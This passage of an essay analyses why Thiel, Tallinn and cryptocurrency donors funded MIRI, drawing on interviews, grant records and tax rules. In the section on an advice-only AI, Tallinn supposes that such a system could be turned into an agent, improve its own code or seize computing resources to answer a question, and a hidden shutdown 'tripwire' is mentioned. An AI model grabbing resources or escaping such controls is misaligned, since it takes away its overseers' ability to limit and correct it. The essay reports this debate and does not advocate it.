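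Thiel's account is partly right. The institute began with a plan to build a self-improving AI and supported OpenCog, and its 2007 appeal put the opportunity before the risk. It also became gloomier, and the 2022 post is as gloomy as he said.

But the institute was worried about danger before Thiel's first known gift. Its people were already lecturing on the subject in 2005, and the matching offer opened that December. Thiel's money in 2007 went to an appeal for *safe* systems. In the February 2011 interview, after a year in which Thiel was the institute's most important donor, its representatives rejected Karnofsky's suggestion that they develop commercial inventions. They feared that spreading knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous and work against their mission. Although they still hoped to build a friendly AI themselves, at a cost of several million dollars a year,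 it's hard to call their position accelerationist.

Thiel may have been remembering his own opinion. In 2007 Bailey asked him about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted humanity to give up research into AI and some other technologies. Thiel replied that the best course was to "just hit the accelerator really hard", because otherwise worse people would develop them first. He did not attribute this view to the institute. He also acknowledged "obviously dangers" in the technologies and wanted to make sure their course was positive. In 2007 a person could hold both views and give happily to the Singularity Institute, because no one was close to building the kind of AI it worried about.

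The word "Luddite" doesn't fit the MIRI of 2015 either. It had just published a research agenda on how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable, which a group opposed to building them would be unlikely to write. Yudkowsky's public campaign to halt advanced AI came in 2023. But MIRI was doing less in public by 2015. It had sold the Singularity Summit in December 2012, cut back its outreach and turned to mathematics. Thiel had spoken at the Summit and thrown a party for it, so he could well have felt that the energy had gone.

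Vassar, one of the people Thiel had backed, was also gone. He left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that sold personalised medical research to wealthy clients. Thiel put $500,000 into it, nearly as much as all of his dated gifts to the institute combined. It's only one case, but it is consistent with Thiel backing people more than a line of research.

The record suggests that Thiel's interests had changed too, although in the Oxford talk only the institute changed. In 2007 he talked about accelerating technologies. From about 2008, Parloff reports, he argued that progress in energy, transport, medicine, space travel and other fields outside computing had been disappointing for decades, and he aimed his science grants at startups that were *not* in information technology. Someone who thinks the world has too little technology has less reason to fund people who worry about too much of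 it.

The 2022 post also cannot explain why he stopped giving, if he stopped when the amounts suggest. Lack of money doesn't explain it either, since his foundation made about $84 million in charitable disbursements from 2014 to 2024, according to the yearly figures in ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*. The talk is good evidence of what Thiel thought of MIRI in 2023, but the 2007 interview is better evidence of why he gave, because he was still giving at the time and had no disappointment to explain.

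### How much of it could have paid for mathematics?

The institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, shortly before it turned to full-time research. All of Thiel's dated gifts came before that workshop. If he kept to $250,000 a year, his money was almost used up by the time the mathematical programme began, and his contribution to it was funding for the early theory that a few fellows and researchers did around 2010, plus whatever money was left.

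If the whole undated $1.1 million instead arrived between 2013 and 2019, it would make up about 5% of the gifts and grants MIRI received in those years. Even the foundation's lifetime total would be only 7% of that amount. Thiel did a great deal to keep MIRI running long enough to start the mathematics, but others paid for nearly all of that work.

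## Why did Jaan Tallinn fund research he said he knew little about?

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer, donated to the Singularity Institute because he thought AI had a serious chance of killing everyone and hardly anyone was trying to prevent it. He did not claim to know how good the institute's research was. Unlike Thiel, he defended his reasons at length to people who disagreed.

Tallinn explained his reasons to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell in a phone call on 10 May 2011, and then in six weeks of emails. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange, which is the fullest statement of a major donor's reasons for supporting the institute. Dario Amodei also joined the call. He later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, in which Tallinn was an early investor.

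Tallinn was already a donor by then, and had put up matching money with Edwin Evans the previous winter. In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas and had found none. Thiel left no record of as thorough a search. Karnofsky suggested that Tallinn may have found no rebuttal because the people best placed to supply one were mostly ignoring the institute. Tallinn was also testing the idea that AI is dangerous, not whether the institute's theory would make it less dangerous.

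### What he knew about the research

Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn answered that his knowledge of its output was "limited". He thought its most important contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem. He had first heard of the problem from the institute, and the AI developers he talked to often hadn't thought about it.

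Tallinn wanted research, and said that tools were clearly worth more than awareness. His example was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if it started to behave abnormally. He also mentioned one piece of the mathematics, a "reflectively consistent" decision theory, which is roughly one that an agent using it would see no reason to replace. He thought designers would need this because an AI that can rewrite its own code might have unintended side effects. So he knew what some of the theory was for, even if he couldn't say how far the institute had got with it.

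Tallinn thought the institute had enough money for its current work, but he wanted it to consider how it could expand the search for answers if it had more. The institute's staff had similarly told Karnofsky in February that they had no immediate plans for additional funding.

These answers make a better case for having founded the institute than for giving it more money. It had already pointed out the problem and could already pay for its research, so a new gift would have to fund something it had not yet planned. A member of LessWrong, a discussion site for the rationalist community, drew a similar conclusion in the comments on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011). The commenter wrote that if later AI could do the theory better, then identifying the problem was 99% of the institute's value, and the institute had already done that.

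### His argument for giving

Tallinn argued that people have disrupted the planet over the past 100,000 years because they are more intelligent than other animals. He found it hard to imagine machines surpassing us in intelligence as far as we surpass insects without the world changing completely.

Tallinn saw at least a 10% chance that general AI would arrive within two decades, by 2031. He put the chance of a "hard takeoff" this century, a jump to superhuman AI too fast for people to react to, in double digits, and did the same for the chance of our dying in an AI disaster. Because nobody could reverse a hard takeoff, there would be no second attempt.

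He compared this situation to having a terminal disease, where the patient is trying to survive and does not weigh up treatments the way a company weighs up products. Even if 2011 was too early to build good tools, Tallinn thought that doing nothing would be much worse. He concluded that the burden of proof fell on anyone who said the institute's work could not be useful.

Karnofsky saw few technical credentials or accomplishments in the team. Tallinn replied that he had programmed computers for most of his life and had dealt with the team's members himself, so he could vouch that they were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He said he knew of only two to five research groups, depending on how one counted, that took safety as seriously, and he wanted many more.

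This is a good argument that somebody should work on the dangers of AI, but a weaker one for funding this institute. A donor still has to choose between approaches, and brilliant researchers who understand the problem may not have a solution. Tallinn's opinion of the team deserves more weight than Thiel's because Tallinn had the background to recognise a good programmer, but that background was less relevant by 2011, when the institute was mostly doing philosophy, mathematics and publicity.

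### Objections from Karnofsky and Amodei

Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet or even the computer existed. Tallinn admitted that nobody knew when anyone would need such tools, and relied on the terminal disease analogy and his 10% estimate. Karnofsky didn't find the estimate unreasonable, but he expected many revolutionary "narrow" AIs, each good at one kind of task, to come before a general one, even if the general one came within 20 years.

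This was the basis of his main objection, which was that by the time anyone needed the institute's theory, someone would probably have a tool that could produce it much faster. One of his examples was a program that did only philosophy, at a superhuman level. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that people working with narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete before general AI arrived. Tallinn agreed that this was possible, but said that one couldn't simply assume such a team would exist, just as one couldn't assume an asteroid would strike that afternoon. He added that the narrow-AI developers he had met were usually unaware of the safety problem, and that those who knew of it often did so because of the institute.

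Karnofsky's objection is strong because it holds even if AI is as dangerous as Tallinn feared. But a philosophy program would help only if it arrived well before the dangerous AI and someone thought to use it on the right problem. Tallinn's remark about developers gives some reason to doubt that they would think to do so.

Karnofsky also suggested to Tallinn that the institute sell something harmless along the way, such as translation software. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use. He was right that a cure doesn't need one, but Karnofsky wanted products partly as evidence of the team's ability, which a donor may reasonably ask for.

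Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague concepts that they most likely wouldn't apply to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected, and their attempts to defuse it might set it off. He also wondered whether research at companies like Google or Facebook would soon change people's view of what intelligent systems are. Tallinn doubted that any company but Google would do this, and expected such surprises from neuroscientists and start-ups instead. His main reply was that intelligence is obviously explosive.

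That argument answers someone who thinks there is no bomb. Amodei worried that the institute might not know what kind of bomb it was, and Tallinn said little about that. Five years later, Open Philanthropy's advisers had a more specific version of the same worry in their doubts about deep learning.

### An AI that only gives advice

Most of the emails concern a design that Karnofsky compared to Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. He imagined a general AI that would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome by what the user wanted, and print the best plan. Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he expected engineers to build it by running something like the human method of prediction on much better hardware.

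He agreed that this machine would be enormously dangerous, because its owner could ask it how to take over the world. But he thought the institute's theory would be irrelevant to it. A malicious owner would ignore research on friendliness, and a well-meaning owner who accepted oversight from other people wouldn't need it.

Tallinn had several replies:

- Someone could easily turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short program that kept asking it what to do and then did it. Tallinn imagined one that asked which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.
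- Its developers would be tempted to ask it for improvements to its own code, especially if they were competing with other groups.
- The prediction step might not be harmless. Given a really hard question, a powerful system might seize more computing resources to answer it.

Karnofsky conceded that the first of these was probably true. On the second, he thought the owner of such a machine would sooner ask it for weapons or medicines, and that the machine might not be able to improve on a method of prediction that evolution had developed over millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn answered that human intelligence evolved recently, and that evolution had been selecting for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking, so there was probably a lot to improve. On the third, Karnofsky insisted that a prediction is just a calculation, and he saw no way for it to interfere with the world.

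Tallinn had the stronger argument about safety, if only because people do connect advisory systems to machines that act. He was less convincing about whether the institute could help. He said that it would study many possible kinds of AI, make it likelier that careful people built the first one, and give them safety tools. These claims could apply to any competent group working on AI safety and don't depend on the institute's mathematics.

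### Too many ANDs

On 24 June Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view, as he understood it, as a probability of at least 99% that the first general AI would be an adviser of this kind, AND that it would have no side effects, AND that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous AI. Tallinn thought this required "too many ANDs" to be true at once. For that reason alone he gave the combination a probability of less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

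The principle is sound, since a combination of claims can never be more likely than its least likely part. But Karnofsky replied that this wasn't quite his position. He thought narrow AI was most likely to make the institute's work obsolete. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and that their conversation would look silly in 50 years. The adviser accounted for most of the remaining cases in which general AI appeared, but those cases were a relatively small part of the total.

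Karnofsky then used Tallinn's objection against him. He wrote that any prediction can be rephrased as a long list of conditions, and that the claim that the institute's work was useful looked to him like such a list. This seems right, because several things all have to go right for the work to be useful. Even if Tallinn was correct that the adviser scenario had less than a 1% chance, that only makes one way for the work to fail unlikely. It doesn't show how often the work would succeed in the other 99% of cases.

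Tallinn's experience as a programmer couldn't settle much in this exchange. Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed much less about how software works than about how people would use AI and about philosophical questions, such as how to act on small probabilities. Tallinn thought their different estimates for the adviser were enough to explain the disagreement.

### How much can a high risk justify?

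An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap in Tallinn's argument. Suppose two donors agree that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone this century. For the institute's theory to prevent this, four more things have to be true. Each percentage below assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Hopeful donor | Doubtful donor |
|---|---|---|
| The danger takes a form that the theory addresses | 50% | 10% |
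| Nobody makes the work obsolete first | 50% | 10% |
| This team solves the problem in time | 10% | 1% |
| AI developers use the solution, and it works | 40% | 10% |
| **All four, multiplied together** | **1%** | **0.001%** |
| **Multiplied by the 20% risk** | **1 in 500** | **1 in 500,000** |

The last row shows the chance that the work saves everyone from a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The donors differ on it by a factor of 1,000, although both put the danger at 20%. If the doubtful donor became certain that AI would kill everyone, the estimate would rise only fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. Tallinn spent most of the exchange defending the 20%, or his version of it. The disagreement about the four conditions mattered more for a donation, and he never gave numbers for them.

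A one-in-500,000 chance of saving seven billion people still saves 14,000 lives on average, so a donor who decides by expected value alone might give anyway. Karnofsky refused to rely on tiny chances of enormous benefits, and the institute's staff told him they also refused. Tallinn wasn't relying on one either, since he described the possibility that the work would matter as "very real".

His own remark about funding adds another condition. The table gives the value of the institute's work as a whole, but a donor has to consider what one more gift would change. If the institute already had enough money for everything it could usefully do, another gift would change nothing, however high the other numbers are.

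Amodei's warning about setting off the bomb adds the risk that the research itself could cause a catastrophe. A two-in-a-million chance of that would cancel the entire benefit for the doubtful donor, while it would take a 1-in-500 chance to cancel it for the hopeful donor.

### From one institute to many

In the 2011 call, Tallinn said the world needed a diversity of research teams, and in the following years he funded a variety of them. *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), an article in Estonian World, describes his part in founding and funding the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He also gave money to Faculty, an AI company that used it to hire safety experts. He told Fortune (2020) that methods for making AI systems transparent were already useful in places like hospitals and might also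 make it much safer to use a system smarter than humans. Because this kind of research already has customers, a donor can find out sooner whether it works.

By 2018 Tallinn was supporting between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. He said he gave seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction, and gave more to those who stayed and became productive. This let him fund theory without deciding whether it was correct, although it is hard for an outsider to tell whether mathematicians are producing anything that matters. He also checked arguments for bugs, as if they were computer code, and gave some weight to those in which he found none. As more people entered the field with plausible arguments, he became less sure of the sudden takeoff he had worried about in 2011.

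Tallinn then left much of the judging to others. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), it began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, money that had come from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design its method of choosing grants. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI and co-wrote *Logical Induction*, so he could read MIRI's proofs, but as a former employee he wasn't a neutral judge of them.

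SFF's assessors change regularly, and the funders' priorities guide but don't bind them. The assessors can disagree sharply with each other. For example, the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) divides a $165,000 grant for mathematical research among several tracks, of which the "Freedom" track recommended $97,000 and the "Fairness" track recommended nothing.

### What the grant records show

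SFF names the source of each grant, so readers can trace Tallinn's own money. The middle column below covers grants for MIRI's general work.

| Period | Tallinn to MIRI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $280,000 | His largest grant of the round |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | $779,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
| 2021–2023 | None | $2,179,000 in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's group |
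| 2024 | $54,000 | $1,621,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| 2025 | Up to $1,607,000, as a match | $1,635,000 to the AI Policy Institute |
| 2026 | None | $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global |

In 2020 MIRI received 23% of the money Tallinn gave through SFF. His support then lapsed from 2021 to 2023, but MIRI had just received its two very large cryptocurrency gifts and may not have applied, so the gap doesn't prove that he had lost interest. When his support resumed, MIRI was turning to policy. Nearly two-thirds of the $2.48 million in the table is the 2025 match, so most of this money was not meant for mathematics.

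The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists a $546,000 grant from Tallinn in the second half of 2022 to AI Impacts, a forecasting project that receives its money through MIRI. Tallinn's personal total on MIRI's donor list rose by exactly the same amount, almost certainly because of this grant. If so, a third of the $1.63 million that MIRI credits to him personally went to forecasting.

MIRI may have credited his 2020 grants to him personally as well, since SFF had no entry on the 2021 list. If so, everything else he had given in his own name by then came to only about $262,000. If all of BERI's $1.1 million came from him, Tallinn had provided between $2.2 million and $3.0 million by late 2021. This was a large sum for MIRI but a small one for him. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), he made a public commitment for the five years to 2024. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy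 Overview* (2025), he reported giving $51 million in 2024, when he had promised $42 million. MIRI's $54,000 was about 0.1% of what he gave that year.

### Technical research or governance?

In 2011 Tallinn wanted tools more than awareness. His recent grants suggest that he now gives high priority to controlling who builds AI and how. He has funded research on devices in computer chips that could enforce limits on how the chips are used, and he has funded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. These grants are imperfect evidence of his opinion, because assessors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommend them. Better evidence is a prize SFF advertises for whoever gets the leading AI companies to start inspecting one another for security risks before they release new systems. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for it, about twice what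 he has given or pledged for MIRI's general work through SFF.

He has continued to fund technical research. In 2023 he gave $3.2 million to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and in 2024 he gave $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, for work on safe AI.

Tallinn still funds MIRI's kind of mathematics, though now mostly elsewhere. In 2025 he gave about $1.3 million to James Payor, John Wentworth, Sam Eisenstat's research programme and the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, an essay by another grantmaker, traces the work of "Abram and Sam", evidently Abram Demski and Eisenstat, from MIRI to AFFINE. In 2026 Tallinn's share of the grants to Eisenstat, AFFINE and Payor was only $111,000, while Dustin Moskovitz gave $799,000. SFF doesn't explain how the two men divided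 the grants, so the drop may reflect an arrangement between them more than a change in Tallinn's view of the theory.

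## What did cryptocurrency gifts change?

People who had made money in cryptocurrency gave MIRI about $24 million between 2014 and 2021, equal to 38% of all the gifts and grants it received from 2010 to 2025. Thiel and Tallinn together have given it at most $7.7 million. MIRI planned to spend the first cryptocurrency gift on hiring full-time mathematicians, and the last two built up the reserves it later drew on. The cryptocurrency donors announced almost no conditions, and nearly three-quarters of their money came from anonymous people who did not publicly explain why they gave.

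| Date | Donor | Gift | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 (reported) | Jed McCaleb | XRP | About $500,000 |
| May 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | Ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 |
| December 2017 | Others, during MIRI's appeal | Mainly bitcoin and ether | About $890,000 |
| 2018 | "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2" | Form unknown | $1.02 million |
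| May 2021 (announced) | Anonymous investor | 3,001 MKR | $15,592,829 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | 1,050 ether | $4,378,159 |

The total leaves out small cryptocurrency gifts made at other times. It includes the 2018 gift, although MIRI did not say whether the investor gave cryptocurrency or cash.

### From XRP to MKR

Jed McCaleb created Ripple, an online payments network with its own currency, XRP. In late 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, decided that MIRI should accept XRP as well as bitcoin, and asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP. In CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, Muehlhauser says he hadn't known that McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research. The gift was MIRI's largest up to then and made up about 40% of its donations in 2014.

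At two cents each, $500,000 worth of XRP is about 25 million XRP, which is hard to convert into money for salaries. MIRI had more XRP than it thought sensible to hold and offered to sell some to its supporters (MIRI, 2014). It exchanged another part for dollars and bitcoin and kept a large share as an investment. MIRI lost money that year on assets it sold, which may have included XRP. In 2021, it took less risk by selling all the donated MKR before announcing the gift.

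Muehlhauser said McCaleb's money would help pay mathematicians to work full time on parts of the Friendly AI problem. No later cryptocurrency gift is as clearly tied to mathematical research.

On 30 May 2017 an Ethereum investor unexpectedly gave $1.01 million, then a record, as MIRI announced in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). Cryptocurrency also made up 66% of the $2.5 million MIRI raised in its appeal that December. About 90% of that share came from Buterin, Christian Calderon, Marius van Voorden and three professional poker players who were matching other people's gifts. The appeal raised twice its highest target, which MIRI had set to cover hiring faster than it expected.

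In 2018 MIRI announced a $1.02 million gift from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who was based in Canada. If MIRI's transparency page is right about the record donor of 2021, that donor presumably made this earlier gift too, so their known total is about $16.6 million whichever of MIRI's accounts is correct.

MIRI was then hiring engineers as well as mathematicians. The two researchers it introduced in the 2018 announcement had been software engineers at PayPal and at Cruise Automation, a self-driving car company. Its summer interns worked mainly on how an agent could trust its successors. The gifts of 2017 and 2018 therefore paid for both agent foundations and newer work, but MIRI didn't publish a breakdown.

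The record gift came in MKR, a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, a project that issues a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady price. Some secondary pages wrongly credit this gift to Buterin, but MIRI puts his lifetime giving at $5.4 million, about a third of what the MKR sold for. The mistake is easy to make because MIRI announced his gift of ether in the same post, and he had given 100 MKR to an Indian Covid fund a few weeks earlier, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin donates over $600,000 to COVID-19 relief fund* (2021). His two known gifts to MIRI account for all but about $269,000 of his lifetime total. He must have given the rest at other times, unless the total includes matching money.

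MIRI's donor list also includes $132,226 from Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded. MIRI does not say when or in what form the money arrived. It lists the firm as a past contributor, which means that less than $500 of the total arrived after April 2021, so almost all of it came well before the firm collapsed in November 2022. The total is 0.2% of MIRI's gifts and grants since 2010, and Alameda gave no known explanation for it.

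### Sudden wealth and surprise gifts

A person who creates or buys a token early can become rich in months, often while young and still writing software. Buterin was 27 when he became the world's youngest cryptocurrency billionaire in May 2021, after the price of ether rose to $3,500, according to The Moscow Times' *World’s Youngest Crypto Billionaire Vitalik Buterin Donates $1Bln to Virus-Hit India* (2021). He gave MIRI 1,050 ether the following week. The gift would have been worth $3.7 million at the $3,500 price, but it was worth $4.4 million when he sent it.

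Giving tokens also takes very little effort, because the donor needs only an address to send them to and doesn't have to meet anyone or fill in an application. That helps explain how two gifts of more than $1 million could surprise MIRI. It already accepted bitcoin in 2013, years before the large gifts arrived.

The surprise of 2021 began with unsolicited gifts to Buterin from the makers of Shiba Inu and other dog-themed tokens, who had sent him enormous quantities as a marketing tactic. In an account republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he recalled thinking that the tokens' rise was probably a bubble, so he hurried to sell some for ether and give money away. Crypto News Australia's *Vitalik Buterin Donates $60 Million to Charity After Dumping Shiba Inu* puts the proceeds at 15,719 ether, then worth about $63 million.

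*Vitalik Buterin Dumps His SHIB, Price Tanks 30% In 1 Hour* (Marquez, 2021) reproduced most of an Ethereum developer's list of the day's recipients. The ether amounts below come from that list, except the GiveWell figure, which comes from Crypto News Australia.

| Recipient | Ether | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 13,292 | 81% |
| MIRI | 1,050 | 6% |
| Methuselah Foundation | 1,000 | 6% |
| Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules | 500 | 3% |
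| An Indian Covid relief fund | 500 | 3% |

These gifts total 16,342 ether, about 620 more than he got for the dog tokens, so if the figures are right, he must have added some ether he already owned. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reported that the Indian fund also received Shiba Inu tokens worth an estimated $1.2 billion. The fund could not have sold so many tokens at that price, but at nominal value, MIRI's $4.4 million was less than 0.4% of what he gave that day.

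MIRI called Buterin's gift a surprise, though several people from effective altruist investing groups had tried to contact him in the days before about donating the dog tokens. They didn't know afterwards whether they had influenced him. The MKR gift probably didn't surprise MIRI, since the donor was a long-time supporter and had set a spending schedule.

### Giving the token or selling it first

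American tax law favours people who give away property that is now worth much more than they paid for it. Suppose a US donor bought tokens for $10,000 more than a year ago and could now sell them for $1 million. Under the current rules in the IRS's *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions*, selling the tokens would produce a taxable gain of $990,000. The example below uses a rate of 20%, the top federal rate on long-term gains, and leaves out surtaxes and state taxes.

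| | Give the tokens | Sell, then give what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable gain | $0 | $990,000 |
| Tax on the gain | $0 | $198,000 |
| Charity receives | $1,000,000 | $802,000 |
| Donor may deduct from income | $1,000,000 | $802,000 |

The charity gets $198,000 more from the tokens because it pays no tax when it sells them. The donor also gets a larger deduction. For donations before 2025, the IRS states that the donor has no taxable gain, and the deduction worked the same way.

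A donor who has held the tokens for a year or less can deduct only the lower of their cost and their current value, which here would be $10,000. A deduction of more than $5,000 requires a professional appraisal. The deduction also can't exceed a certain percentage of the donor's income, as The National Law Review explains, so someone with a fortune in tokens and a modest salary might be unable to use all of it.

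Even with a full deduction, the donor loses money by giving. If each deducted dollar saves 35 cents of income tax, giving the tokens saves the donor $350,000. Selling them would have left the donor with $802,000, so the gift makes the donor $452,000 poorer. The loss would be the same with any other American public charity. Tax can therefore explain why donors give tokens instead of cash, and perhaps why they give in a year of large gains, but not why they choose MIRI.

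It's unclear whether these rules applied to any of the largest donors. MIRI has not disclosed where the donor of the MKR pays tax. The second Ethereum investor gave through a fund that offers tax advantages to Canadians, which suggests some attention to Canadian tax rather than American. Buterin is Russian-Canadian, and his tax residence in 2021 is undocumented. His approach would have been a poor way to save American tax, because an American who swapped dog tokens for ether would have had to report a taxable exchange, while one who gave away ether held for years would not.

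### The terms of the largest gift

The MKR donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the money a year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI announced no other terms, such as research milestones, though it and the donor may have agreed to some privately.

A schedule like this prevents a charity from spending a windfall on a burst of hiring and running out of money two years later. It also suits a donor who can't judge the research, because any accountant can check how much of a gift MIRI spent in 2023.

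The limit of $2.5 million a year controlled how fast MIRI spent one gift, but it had much less effect on MIRI's total spending because MIRI had other money. MIRI spent an average of $6.2 million a year from 2022 to 2024, so $2.5 million covered about 40% of its costs. If it wanted to spend more, it could use Buterin's gift or its older reserves, and this was safer because it knew another $2.5 million would be available the next year.

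The donor also had no way to respond to bad results, because they handed over everything at the start. If they had kept the tokens and sent $2.5 million each January only after a satisfactory year, they could have stopped after the first payment if the research went badly and given the rest to someone else. By then MIRI had been keeping most of its new research private for more than two years, so outsiders had even less to judge than before.

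Paying the whole gift at once had advantages. MIRI locked in about $5,200 per token by selling immediately, while a donor who paid in instalments would have carried the risk of a fall in the price. A guaranteed sum is also more useful than a conditional one for hiring researchers to do slow theoretical work. If payments had depended on showing progress every January, MIRI might have chosen problems that produce results within a year.

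The announced terms didn't limit the subject of the work either, although MIRI ranked the gift among the largest contributions to its "research program". More than a third of the money became available only in 2025, after MIRI had begun to move toward policy and governance. A donor who gave in 2021 to support mathematics could therefore have ended up funding policy work, but there is no record of whether this donor minded.

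MIRI announced no conditions at all on the gifts from McCaleb and Buterin.

### Why McCaleb gave

McCaleb is the only one of these large donors known to have published his reasons for giving to MIRI. He explained them in *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post for one of MIRI's winter fundraisers. The post mentions Stellar, which he co-founded in 2014, so he wrote it after the XRP gift. He was also an adviser to MIRI.

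McCaleb expected human-level AI much sooner than people imagined, and thought it would transform life for better or worse. As AI systems became more capable, being able to check their decisions and goals would matter more. MIRI was working on reliable agents that could learn human values, and on better ways for such agents to make decisions. McCaleb also liked that MIRI was a nonprofit, because he thought research that didn't need to make money would be "safer and more neutral".

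This is closer to MIRI's research than anything Thiel said. McCaleb knew that MIRI studied how agents make decisions, and he gave a reason why that might matter. But he didn't mention any results or explain how a theory of ideal agents would help anyone check a real system. His point about profit is fair but incomplete. A company may well hide problems in a product it wants to sell, but a nonprofit with nothing to sell can still be wrong, and it has no customers to discover its mistakes.

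McCaleb also sounded more certain than the researchers, who had admitted that nobody could yet say why a working smarter-than-human system should be trusted. He wrote that by supporting organisations like MIRI, "we're putting the safeguards in place". He wanted to persuade other people to donate, so he had little reason to dwell on doubts, and his private reasons may have been more cautious.

More recently, McCaleb has committed $1 billion to building AI that can do tasks as well as people, according to Cryptonewz. That is more than 1,000 times his recorded gifts to MIRI. He called AI the most transformative thing humans will ever create and said he had "been wanting to work on AI the whole time". He wasn't explaining his support for MIRI, but his remarks make it more likely that he was interested in AI before he was rich. They also show that he never saw MIRI's work as a reason not to build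 the technology.

### What Buterin did and didn't explain

Buterin does not seem to have publicly explained his gifts to MIRI. He has said a good deal about his giving in general and about the ideas MIRI worked on, but we can only guess at his reasons from those comments.

In an interview published in July 2024 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described the 2021 gifts as "a pretty broad spray across a bunch of things", with the largest share going to global public health. He "fully identified" with effective altruism at the time, and had absorbed it online from LessWrong, GiveWell and the blog Slate Star Codex. He considered effective altruists in Berkeley much more focused on AI. He said his approach to charity was to "half-ass" every philosophy that seemed sane, just as he cut down on sugar, ate more vegetables and skipped some meals without fully adopting any diet.

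A donor who spreads his gifts like this doesn't have to decide whether MIRI's theory is right. If he thinks the theory has a reasonable chance of mattering, he can give MIRI 6% of the ether and put most of the rest where the benefits are easier to measure. Tallinn also funded many projects, but nearly always to prevent human extinction. Buterin's gifts served different goals, so a mistake about MIRI would have mattered even less to his giving as a whole.

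In the same interview he estimated the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%, down slightly from the year before. He might have given to MIRI because of this risk, but the interview came about three years after his larger gift and he didn't connect the two. He also distinguished causes where a donor can hardly do harm, such as malaria bed nets, from areas where it's hard to tell whether the total effect is good or bad. AI research seems to belong in the second group. He warned AI safety advocates against assuming they were right, but didn't say whether these doubts applied to MIRI.

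Buterin's interest in the mathematics is easier to document. In December 2014 he urged cryptocurrency developers to "reach out to LessWrong more" so that they would know about advanced computer science and game theory, according to the post *Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin mentions LessWrong*. Three weeks later, in *Superrationality and DAOs*, Buterin (2015) asked what organisations gain by running on fixed, public code. Superrationality is the idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to make the same choice, and so should cooperate. This is very close to MIRI's problem of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. He warned that the post contained "crazy ideas" which he didn't necessarily think were more than 50% likely to be correct.

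That same month an account named vbuterin joined DanielVarga's (2015) LessWrong discussion about corrupting a vote by promising a bribe that the briber never has to pay. By July 2016 Buterin was arguing that cryptocurrency designers and AI safety researchers face fundamentally the same problem of controlling something complex and clever with simple rules that are hard to change later. Tallinn had commented on his draft. Buterin thought decision theories from AI safety could be useful to organisations that run on public code.

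Buterin knew what some of MIRI's theory was about and had possible uses for it in cryptocurrency. That may have made the research look less speculative to him than it did to Open Philanthropy's advisers, but it doesn't mean he had checked whether the research would make AI safer.

### Did crypto wealth make people patient?

One explanation for all this money is that getting rich from cryptocurrency makes people more tolerant of long bets. They put money or years of work into something most experts dismissed, and it paid off, so they might not be troubled when experts dismiss MIRI. They might also find it easier to risk a fortune made in a few months than one saved over a career.

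Buterin's experience partly fits this. He told 80,000 Hours that speculation in dog-themed coins produces transaction fees, which help pay for research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a fact without revealing anything else. He has therefore seen frivolous money support serious mathematics, some of which led to working demonstrations. But his ether donations in 2021 suggest that any special taste for long bets he gained from sudden wealth was fairly weak. They went mainly to GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them. Only 16% went to MIRI, the Methuselah Foundation and the Charter Cities Institute, whose projects could take decades to succeed or fail.

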